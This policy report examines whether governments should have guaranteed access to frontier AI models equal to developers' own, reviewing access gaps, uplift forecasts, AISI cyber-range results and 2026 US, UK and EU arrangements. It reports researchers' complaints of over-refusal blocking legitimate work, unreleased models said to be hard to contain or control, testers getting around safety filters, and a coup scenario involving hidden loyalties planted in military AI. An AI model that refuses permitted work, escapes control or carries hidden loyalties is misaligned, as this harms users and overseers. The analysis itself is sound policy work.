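# Should Governments Have Guaranteed Access Parity with Frontier AI Developers?

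## What access parity means and how large the gap is

Guaranteed access parity is a proposal to give governments a secure right to use artificial intelligence (AI) models about as capable as those frontier developers use themselves. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These commercial firms largely decide when to make a new model available, to whom and on what terms.

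A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the many billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run the model without the developer's help or permission. Frontier developers' customers normally don't get a copy. Instead, they send requests over the internet to a model running on machines the developer controls, and the developer can reject a request, slow the service or close the account. The developer also adds safeguards by training the model to refuse some requests, filtering requests and answers, and setting rules of use.

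The developer's own staff may work without some of those safeguards. They also use internal models, which the company has not released and may never release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal models more broadly, including any model that staff use for privileged work, such as AI research or maintaining training infrastructure, even if customers can buy it. The narrower definition is more useful here because a model on general sale creates less inequality of access.

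The access gap is the difference between what a developer's staff can do with its models and what outsiders can do. Access parity means that this gap is small. Nardo (2026) set out both ideas in *Model access for third-parties*, with safety researchers and independent auditors in mind. Nardo mostly leaves out governments, reasoning that they probably have leverage over the companies that other outsiders lack, and is a little worried about a government having much better access than the public. But the gap has much the same causes for a ministry as for a research group, and the post is the clearest account of them.

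### Five sources of the gap

Nardo lists five mechanisms, in descending order of likely severity. The first is non-release, in which the developer keeps its best model to itself or shares it with a few chosen partners. Nardo observed in late June 2026 that the public could not buy the most powerful internal models at any price. He thought it plausible that the generation then arriving would be the last that almost anyone could buy, and a follow-up comment puts the chance at perhaps 10%. A sceptical reader asked how the companies would keep their revenue growing if they stopped releasing better models. The suggested answers were that they could keep selling the existing generation, show investors the new models in private, take government money or find other lines of business. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, which so far favours the sceptic's view.

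Deployment lag is the milder version, in which outsiders get the model some time after staff do. In August 2026 OpenAI described Astra, the first of those GPT-6 models, as "an upcoming model" while its staff were already running preliminary evaluations of it. These lags did little harm while successive models were close in ability. Nardo expects them to lengthen as governments become more involved in release decisions and vetting takes longer, and guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months.

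The post is less concerned about safeguards. Nardo had not seen safety researchers complain that refusals were blocking their work, but several replied with such complaints. One wrote that cyber safeguards had been "a huge issue" for the team's research on controlling AI systems. Another, whose work on strategy and concepts is not obviously dangerous, had run into blocks reasonably often in about five days with Fable, Anthropic's public model. Developers have also been tightening these controls. OpenAI tested its models on attempts to trick them into forbidden cyber assistance and found that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, against 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The public would presumably want most of those refusals, but they mean that customers and staff may get quite different service from the same weights.

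Fourth, even when a model is on sale, its price or usage caps may keep outsiders from running it on the scale that the developer's staff do. Nardo expects prices to rise, because newer models use more chips per task and the chips have other profitable uses, but thinks philanthropists could cover the bill if developers charged no markup. A rich state could too, but both might be unable to buy enough computing capacity at short notice if the developer has already committed its chips to its own research.

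The last source is elicitation, which means getting more out of a model. It includes fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, and scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work through a long job in steps. A developer's staff can do all of this to an internal model, but outsiders often cannot. Nardo doubts that this matters much, because skills that developers train into a model for their own tasks should carry over to similar work elsewhere. Nardo makes an exception for work unlike the developer's own, such as policy analysis or reasoning whose results are hard to check. Much government work is like this, so the state could lose more here than a safety laboratory would.

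### Inspecting a model and using it

One reply to Nardo's post separates studying a model from using it to get work done, a distinction that recurs throughout the debate about governments. Inspection access is for studying and testing a model. Operational access is for using it in the government's own work, such as defending networks, analysing intelligence or drafting regulations.

The case for inspection access is the older of the two. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, pointed out that once developers restricted access to their models, outsiders needed special arrangements to do important safety research on them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, now has such an arrangement. AISI's *Incident Report* describes its testing conditions as deliberately permissive, with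 open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave both bodies non-public versions of their filters, and the testers found ways around them that the companies then used to strengthen the safeguards.

Testers and users also have different technical needs. A tester wants to fine-tune the model, look at its internal workings and write the opening words of its answers to see how it continues. A user wants high volume, reliability and few needless refusals over many months. An organisation can therefore have one kind of access without the other. Nardo notes that organisations such as UK AISI and METR, an independent evaluator, have access to models before release but, to Nardo's knowledge, cannot use the best internal models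 to speed up their own research.

### How much parity, and how firmly held

The meaning of "parity" also depends on whose access governments would match. There are four plausible levels, and each leaves a different part of the gap open.

| Level of parity | What the government can do | What still separates it from the developer's staff |
|---|---|---|
| With the public | Buy the service that any customer can buy | All five sources of the gap |
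| With trusted partners | Use selected models before general release, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Models the developer shares with nobody, and any limits in the partnership |
| With the developer's staff | Use internal models when staff do, on similar terms | Staff's know-how, and dependence on the developer's machines |
| Possession of the weights | Run and modify its own copy | The need for chips and skilled people, and every model trained after the copy |

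A trusted partner is an organisation that may use a powerful model before general release. The criteria for choosing partners can be narrow. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared its Mythos model with selected organisations that run critical computer infrastructure. Even a safety group with the best security in the world would not have been included, although Nardo had expected good security to be what qualified an organisation.

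Possession of the weights differs in kind from the levels above it in the table because a government with its own copy no longer needs the developer to keep a service running, and the developer cannot see what the government does with the model or switch it off. But if the developer trains a better model three months later, the government is behind again unless its right extends to each successor. The government's copy is also a target for theft by foreign spies.

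How easily the government could lose its access is a separate question. A voluntary agreement is the weakest basis for access, because it lasts only as long as the company wishes. One commenter on Nardo's post recalled that around 2023 outside researchers could get GPT-4's base model, the version before it was trained to be an assistant, by sending a Slack message. Nobody had promised that this access would continue, and another commenter replied that no non-public model is so easy to get now.

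Access is guaranteed, as the term is used here, when a contract or a law prevents the developer from withdrawing it at will. A contract binds the company for a set term and gives the government a remedy if the company breaks it, but the company must first agree to it and can bargain for exceptions. A statute can bind every developer, including one that would rather not deal with the government, for as long as the legislature keeps it in force.

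How much access a government has is a separate question from how firmly that access is guaranteed. California's SB 53, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This statutory duty gives the state some information but no use of any model. An agency that a company voluntarily lets use its internal models would have extensive access but no guarantee of keeping it. Guaranteed parity in the full sense means access equal to that of the developer's staff, secured by contract or statute.

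### A forecast of the gap

How much this matters depends on how large the gap is and whether it is growing. Nardo uses simple mathematics to argue that it will grow. Let U(T) be the uplift at time T from the best internal model, meaning the factor by which AI multiplies the pace of research. An outsider who is a fixed time δ behind has an uplift of U(T − δ), so the gap is the ratio U(T) / U(T − δ).

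If uplift grows exponentially, a fixed lag always leaves outsiders with the same fraction of insiders' uplift. With a lag of one doubling period, that fraction is half. If growth is faster than exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before, the fraction shrinks over time.

Nardo illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures Model, a quantitative forecast by the AI Futures Project. The forecast has three milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) beats the best human experts at virtually every task, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) comes after that. The ratios below come from dividing one uplift figure by another.

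| Forecast date and milestone | Insiders' uplift | Three months behind | Ratio | Six months behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028, Automated Coder | 2.8x | 2x | 1.4 | 1.5x | 1.9 |
| February 2029, TED-AI | 84x | 9x | 9 | 3.3x | 25 |
| May 2029, ASI | 1,700x | 84x | 20 | 9x | 189 |

On these numbers, AI makes insiders' research 84 times as fast in February 2029 and makes the research of outsiders three months behind 9 times as fast, a ratio of about 9. By May the outsiders have reached 84x, but the insiders are at 1,700x and the ratio is about 20. The ratio grows while the lag stays at three months because the speedup's doubling time shortens, which the figures imply is from roughly four weeks to roughly three.

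These are forecasts about software research, and the outsiders' figures for June 2028 have question marks in the original. Nardo expects the table to overstate the gap for outsiders, because they will mostly work in fields where AI helps less than in software. The table should also overstate the gap for most government departments, though it may do so less for an agency that attacks or defends computer networks.

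The table fits forecasts from spring 2026, but forecasts have since moved earlier. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put one forecaster's median for the Automated Coder in mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development, which would be more than a year ahead of the table's date. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. They attribute a factor of 1.7 to AI itself.

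Less than three months before that estimate, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The gap may therefore open sooner than Nardo supposed, but a model so quickly at odds with events is a poor basis for trusting any particular ratio, whether 9 or 20. The estimate also indicates how large the gap could be now. If AI has raised the overall pace of progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, then even a rival with no AI help would be slower by only that factor, other things being equal.

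Other measures give larger numbers. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that Mythos Preview increased its staff's productivity fourfold on average. Research does not speed up in proportion, because experiments also need computing power, and Lifland and colleagues warn that people's own reports of how much AI helps them may be too optimistic. The research gap therefore looks real but fairly modest for now, and the large ratios are forecasts that may or may not come true on schedule.

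### A measured gap in cyber capability

There is harder evidence in cybersecurity. On 1 December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported how three OpenAI models performed on AISI's most difficult cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks. GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all twelve of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all eleven it completed. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

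*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network belonging to a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research divisions, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. SpecterOps, a security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login for it. Its task was to recover the scrambled form of the research division administrator's password, which amounts to control of that division's Windows systems. AISI had not planted a route for the models to find, and it gave them only the objective.

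Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so a member of the public using Astra would not get the same results.
- No security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the intrusion.
- AISI had turned off one layer of Windows protection, which worked badly in the simulation, and the software patches dated from before September 2026.
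- A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.
- The network was small and kept entirely on the firm's premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services.

These caveats make the result a less reliable prediction of what Astra could do to a real bank or ministry. They affect the comparison with Sol much less, because Sol failed on the same range.

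The comparison is between two generations of model, so it does not directly measure the gap between staff and outsiders. The difference in ability becomes an access gap while only the developer has the newer generation. When OpenAI was evaluating Astra in August, an outsider limited to Sol lacked an ability that OpenAI's staff may already have had, although the August version of Astra was not necessarily identical to the one AISI tested.

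A jump from never to always also exaggerates the difference in general skill. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a test that the security firm Irregular ran with OpenAI on a wider set of 226 hacking challenges. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, or 38% against 15%. A model that solves two and a half times as many challenges can succeed on a long task where the weaker model fails, because every step has to work. There can also be a gap between models with the same pass rate. Both Astra models solved the AISI range every time, but the median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A government with only GPT-6 Astra could do the same job at about two and a half times the cost.

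### What the companies have not released

Customers can now use some form of the models in these tests. The evidence is thinner for models still inside the companies. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have put on sale. The article cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. According to the article, staff were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought that training should stop altogether.

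The sources are anonymous, and the article does not measure the gap between internal and public models, but it does cite visible work. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. In the replies as quoted, neither company disputes that the stronger models exist.

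If the sources are right, models that developers withhold are becoming the largest part of the gap, as Nardo expected, and the reason for withholding them is a problem for anyone who wants parity. Earlier government access could shrink a lag caused by slow vetting or commercial caution. But when a developer holds a model back because its own staff cannot reliably control it, equal access would mean running that model in a second place.

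Outsiders cannot currently check how wide this part of the gap is. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose how far their internal models diverge from public ones in fields such as cyber-offence, how those internal models score on a few standard tests of AI research, and what share of internal computing those models use. They accept that some of this information is commercially sensitive, and that news of a developer shifting much of its computing power to internal use could push competitors to do the same. They suggest that developers report such details confidentially to regulators.

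## What access governments have in late 2026

As of December 2026, governments have several ways to access frontier models, most of them introduced within the past year. Those meant for everyday government work mostly provide models the public can already buy. Government testers get access to some models earlier, but in the United States and Britain they need the developer's consent.

### Models for the government's own work

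The Pentagon adopted the term "AI model parity" in January 2026, in a modest sense. In a strategy memo of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for military users to get the latest models within 30 days of public release. Even if the department always met this target, it could be up to a month behind the public, and further behind the developer's staff. If public models trail the best internal ones by three to six months, as Nardo guesses, military users would be up to seven months behind those internal models.

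Thirty days would still be quick for the Pentagon, which must authorise software before anyone can use it on its networks. GenAI.mil, one of the projects in the memo, is supposed to give three million military and civilian staff the leading American models at every classification level.

The department wants looser safeguards than the public gets. It seeks models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications, and it gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts that Anthropic refused such terms and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A government that insists on looser rules may have fewer suppliers, which would make it harder to get every leading model within a month.

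The memo binds the department's officials but no company. Officials must treat 30-day delivery as a primary criterion when they buy models, so a slow vendor risks losing sales. A contract could also make the target binding on the vendor. In November the Pentagon renamed the responsible office the Super Intelligence Office. Its mission and existing programmes continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), so the 30-day instruction presumably still stands.

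President Trump set a similar aim for the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. Section 2(a) makes it policy to give national security professionals "the most advanced frontier models" without delay. That phrase could cover internal models, but the concrete instruction in section 4(a) is narrower. It gave the heads of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their purchasing so that they can quickly bring in models from several vendors. The stated purpose is to close the gap between what the public has and what the national security workforce has. Closing that gap means catching up with ordinary customers, who are ahead.

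NSPM-11 does not require developers to supply anything. Agencies have to get what they want through their contracts, including protection against vendors disabling a system that a mission depends on.

The firmest promise of operational access comes from a commercial agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced a deal with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, running from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028. OpenAI extended the same offer to state, local and tribal governments. About 23 million public employees are eligible, and more than a million of them already had ChatGPT through earlier agreements. The licence fee falls from $15 a month per user to zero, and usage costs half the normal price, with no minimum commitment.

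The free licence and usage discount mainly narrow the part of the access gap caused by price. Heavy users could save more from the discount than from the free licence. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's cyber range cost $168. If that were the normal price, a 50% discount would save $84 per run, which is more than five months of one user's licence fee.

The offer also includes special terms for cyber defenders. Every verified government body qualifies for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's advanced access tier for defenders, at half price. Defenders can also apply for Daybreak Red, at the standard price, for work such as finding new vulnerabilities and checking whether they can be exploited. With these tiers, the help government security teams get from the model may be closer to what trusted partners get than to what ordinary customers get. But the announcement includes no promise of access to internal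 models and no deadline for supplying new models. The agreement therefore gives agencies fairly secure access at roughly the same level as the public's.

### Testing by CAISI and the UK's AISI

The US government's testers have more access than its ordinary users. On 5 May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024. It has since renegotiated those two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

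The agreements cover evaluations before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. CAISI may have evaluated one model several times, and some evaluations may have taken place after release, so the figure does not show how many internal models CAISI has seen.

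Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. For the models it receives, CAISI gets early access and encounters few refusals, much as the developer's staff do. But this access is for inspection, and gives no agency a model for everyday work. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, also has an arrangement with Anthropic in which embedded AI specialists with security clearances help evaluate and harden commercial models. That could also reduce the government's disadvantage in know-how.

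None of this access is guaranteed. NIST mentions no duty to submit every model and no penalty for a company that stops taking part. What the government wants can also change, as the renegotiation showed. According to Gizmodo, White House officials later told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, which limits what the public learns but doesn't reduce the testers' access.

Voluntary access has proved fragile in Britain, where UK AISI's access in 2026 seems to have varied from model to model, at the companies' discretion. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Yet AISI's December results for the two Astra models came from versions without cyber safeguards. Ordinary customers cannot get those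 versions, so OpenAI must have cooperated at some point.

A foreign government's access may also depend on Washington. O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models in June. Two months later it was still unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the new American rules, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). An ally's testers could therefore lose access even when the developer is willing to give it.

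### The 30-day window

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the closest the United States has come to a general scheme for early government access. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. It applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the NSA designates using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. A model that excels at biology or AI research but is mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Because the benchmark is secret, it is also hard for outsiders to tell which models are covered.

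Once a model qualifies, its developer can give the federal government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The government also helps the developer choose those partners. The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, but its earlier access puts it ahead of the rest on the scale of parity, though still behind the developer's staff.

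The order sets thirty days as a maximum, so a developer that offered only three would still be within its terms. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft had a 90-day window. Developers can also decline to take part, because the framework is voluntary and section 3(c) rules out using it as authority for mandatory licences, preclearance or permits.

The access clause does not limit the government to testing, although it allows for conditions on use, confidentiality and intellectual property. Another part of the order clearly concerns operational access. It directs CISA, the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, to help users such as federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

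CISA got full access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview about a week before 17 June, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This gave the agency the same access as trusted partners such as those in Project Glasswing. The White House had not yet given CISA clear parameters for using the model, which suggests that an agency can obtain a model without being ready to use it.

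### The unpublished framework

The order left the details to a framework, which officials presented to companies at the White House on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies present, and that the companies agreed to the arrangement. The administration had still not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the document, so they had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Public knowledge of its contents therefore comes largely from unnamed sources.

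Those sources describe a framework for closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework defines neither term clearly. Many companies with less advanced systems would probably not be covered. Officials from various parts of the administration would share the review, with no single agency in charge. In September, sources were still unsure how a developer should approach the government and who there would have access to the model. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes similar uncertainty about the trusted-partner programme.

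Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. This helps testers, because results for an unfinished model may not hold for the final one, but it also means the government gets access later than the developer. If a developer's staff start using a model six months before trusted partners get it, a government using the whole 30-day window still gets access about five months after the staff do.

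During the review, models would also stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean that the developer's staff would lose some or all of their access while the government evaluates the model. If so, the framework would narrow the gap by holding staff back for up to a month. But the reported wording is loose and could mean only that few people may handle the copy under review. In either case, this limit would be a weak form of parity, since staff could have been working with earlier versions for months.

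### Models with no planned release

The order's timing may leave a loophole. A developer counts the 30 days back from the date it plans to release a model to partners, so a model it never plans to release has no such date. Mills reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have been discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

The order's wording partly counts against this reading. Whether a model is covered depends on its capabilities, regardless of any plan to sell it, and the framework is supposed to let developers consult the government about models still "under development". A company could therefore ask the NSA director to designate a purely internal model. But from the designation, the government would learn only that a powerful model exists. Access is governed by a separate clause, which does refer to planned release.

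A developer could also volunteer an internal model outside any window, since the order doesn't forbid it. CAISI's evaluations of unreleased models show that developers sometimes share models early, though those models may have been intended for customers. A company cannot avoid the window just by forgoing a public launch, because planning to share the model with even one trusted partner should bring it within the clause.

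The loophole is therefore real but fairly narrow. It covers models that a developer shares with nobody, and the gap between staff and outsiders is greatest for these models. The request for near-final models makes it more likely that the framework leaves them out too. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, wants the government to clarify that developers must disclose a system at any stage of development if it is at or above the state of the art, as measured by the classified benchmark. Disclosure would then no longer depend on a release date, but an agency still couldn't use the model unless the rule gave it a right of access as well as a right to be told.

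### Legal rights in Europe and California

The European Union has a firmer right to inspect models than the American or British testers have. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when other information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through the developer's online interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts as evaluators. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

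The Commission is guaranteed this access only for investigating a model, not for running its own departments on one. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies place on the EU market. Its preamble excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An American company's private research model could easily fall outside the Act.

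Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give independent evaluators adequate free access to the most capable marketed versions of their models, including those with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as similarly safe to one already assessed are exempt. The chapter also provides for outside evaluation before a model goes on the market, with exceptions. The evaluators need not work for a government, so a government may learn from their results without having access to the model. Signing is voluntary, but the Code gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

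California's SB 53 is one of the few laws that deal directly with internal models. It requires developers to send risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule if they notify the office. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The duty covers models that are never released, so SB 53 is broader than Executive Order 14409 on this point. But the developer writes the summary, and the provision gives the office no right to test the model, so the office would struggle to notice if the summary understated the danger.

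### The Super Intelligence Force

American policy could change again early in 2027. On 4 October 2026 President Trump created an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press article *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).

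The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The task force has also asked the president's science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, in biosecurity and dual-use applications, and in "model control and accountability". The review was still under way on 3 December, when Wasinger and Yang (2026) published their own proposals for it in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*.

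The task force's work so far concerns information more than access. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. The task force is also following up a voluntary accord from September in which AI companies promised stronger internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* expects the group to let the industry set its own standards at first, and then to assess whether it needs backing from an executive order or legislation. Neither the incident-reporting system nor the accord's main promises would let officials use an internal model.

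The table sets out the position in December 2026, with "use" standing for operational access.

| Arrangement | What the government gets, and when | Purpose | Level of parity | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon memo | New models within 30 days of public release | Use | The public, up to a month late | Instruction to officials; binds a company only through a contract |
| NSPM-11 | Faster purchase of leading models | Use | The public | Instruction to officials; binds a company only through a contract |
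| OpenAI's government offer | Models on sale, from October 2026 to December 2028 | Use | The public, with better terms for cyber defenders | Agreement for a fixed term |
| CISA's access to Mythos Preview | A model for selected organisations, since June 2026 | Use | Trusted partners | No known guarantee |
| CAISI agreements | Some models before release, often with fewer safeguards | Inspection | Close to staff for the models it receives | Voluntary agreements |
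| UK AISI | Models that developers choose to submit | Inspection | Varies by model | Voluntary |
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | Covered models up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Mainly inspection | Between trusted partners and staff | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Models on the EU market, when the Commission requests access | Inspection | The public, with deeper technical access | Statute, with fines |
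| EU Code of Practice | Results from independent evaluators, before and after release | Inspection by outsiders | None directly for the government | Voluntary commitment |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Information | None | Statute, with penalties |

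## The case for guaranteeing the state equal access

The case for guaranteed parity in the full sense, with operational access equal to that of the developer's staff, has five premises:

1. Private companies will have better models than the state.
2. Better models give whoever controls them power, through cyberattacks, strategic planning, persuasion and weapons design.
3. A state without comparable models cannot defend itself, enforce its laws or check what companies tell it.
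4. A company can withdraw voluntary access, perhaps just when the state needs it most.
5. Equal access, secured by contract or law, would restore the balance.

These premises come from separate writings on coups, state capacity and unreleased models, and most of the writers recommend something milder than parity. Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the NSA, sounded more ambitious in August 2026 when he said of models across the commercial market, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). He did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

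### How long the companies will stay ahead

The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones, a shorter lead than the three to six months Nardo expects. Some of the delay is routine, because engineers need weeks to train a new model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later.

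The state would fall seriously behind only if companies had a reason to keep their best models to themselves for longer. In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Oscar Delaney argues that a model that speeds up research is worth more to its developer if rivals can't use it. Google already had a coding assistant, trained on its own data, that only its staff could use. This incentive grows as models get better at AI research, and some important systems may never be released. Delaney says that policymakers are "flying blind". He proposes mandatory transparency about internal models, earlier testing by CAISI and government help with security, but none of these would let an agency use the models for its own work.

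Competition has so far kept leads short. Anthropic withheld the first version of Mythos because of its hacking ability, but within months Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had introduced models with similar capabilities, according to Defense One. So the first premise is true today in a weak form, with leads that last months. A lasting lead would probably require one company to automate its research well before the others.

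### From exclusive access to political power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of how such a lead could become political power. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills needed to seize power, a level they described in April 2025 as far beyond existing models. One danger they identify is exclusive access, in which a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else.

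Access to the best models would first narrow to fewer companies as training costs rose, and a company that automated AI research could pull away from the rest. Access would then narrow within the leading company. Management would have good reason to keep dangerous capabilities from most employees, but a chief executive could demand an unrestricted and unmonitored version, citing reasons such as productivity or legal liability. AI systems would also replace the researchers who now need the models for their work. Eventually, only a few senior people might know what the best models could do, and they could hide it from everyone else.

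Forethought illustrates what could follow with a scenario in which a company automates its own research and then most other work. The company replaces its employees, makes years' worth of inventions in months, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones, uses them against key military and government officials, and takes over as head of state.

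Other routes to seizing power need less industry. If the armed forces already relied on autonomous weapons, company leaders could hack them, or could have planted a hidden loyalty in the AI before the military bought it. They might not need to control many of the weapons. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained that plotters succeed by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won. He gave the example of someone with a tenth of the forces who seizes key buildings and announces victory on the radio. If nobody dares to object, the rest may go along with a leader they dislike.

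Davidson also explained that AI gives plotters a large strategic advantage if they can deny similarly powerful AI to their opponents. He was discussing heads of state, whom the coup report treats as at least as great a danger as company leaders, but his reasoning also applies to companies. If the government has the same models as a company, the company's leaders lose much of that advantage.

How readily capability turns into power depends on the field. In cybersecurity it already does, because an attack needs little besides software and computers. The Astra models' results on AISI's range are one example, and the NSA is reportedly using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Weapons take longer because they have to be manufactured. The drone scenario assumes robots that can replace manual workers, and a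 company building them in large numbers would be hard to miss, although Forethought argues that automation would make a secret build-up easier. Strategy and persuasion need no factories, but even excellent advice can't ensure that voters or judges go along with it. The second premise is therefore well supported in cybersecurity but depends mostly on forecasts elsewhere.

### The debate over Project Glasswing

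In the spring of 2026, commentators could apply the idea of exclusive access to an actual model, Mythos. Anthropic had shared it through Project Glasswing with partners including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Some commentators thought a model this good at finding and exploiting software flaws reduced the number of people needed to disrupt a country at a critical moment. They also worried that one private company was deciding, by its own criteria, who could prepare for such an attack.

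The forum post *Dawn of the “national security” tier of AI* asked what the point of state hackers would be if Glasswing's partners had more hacking power than the NSA. It predicted that the most capable models would end up in a separate national security tier, possibly through government partnerships that amounted to a kind of nationalisation.

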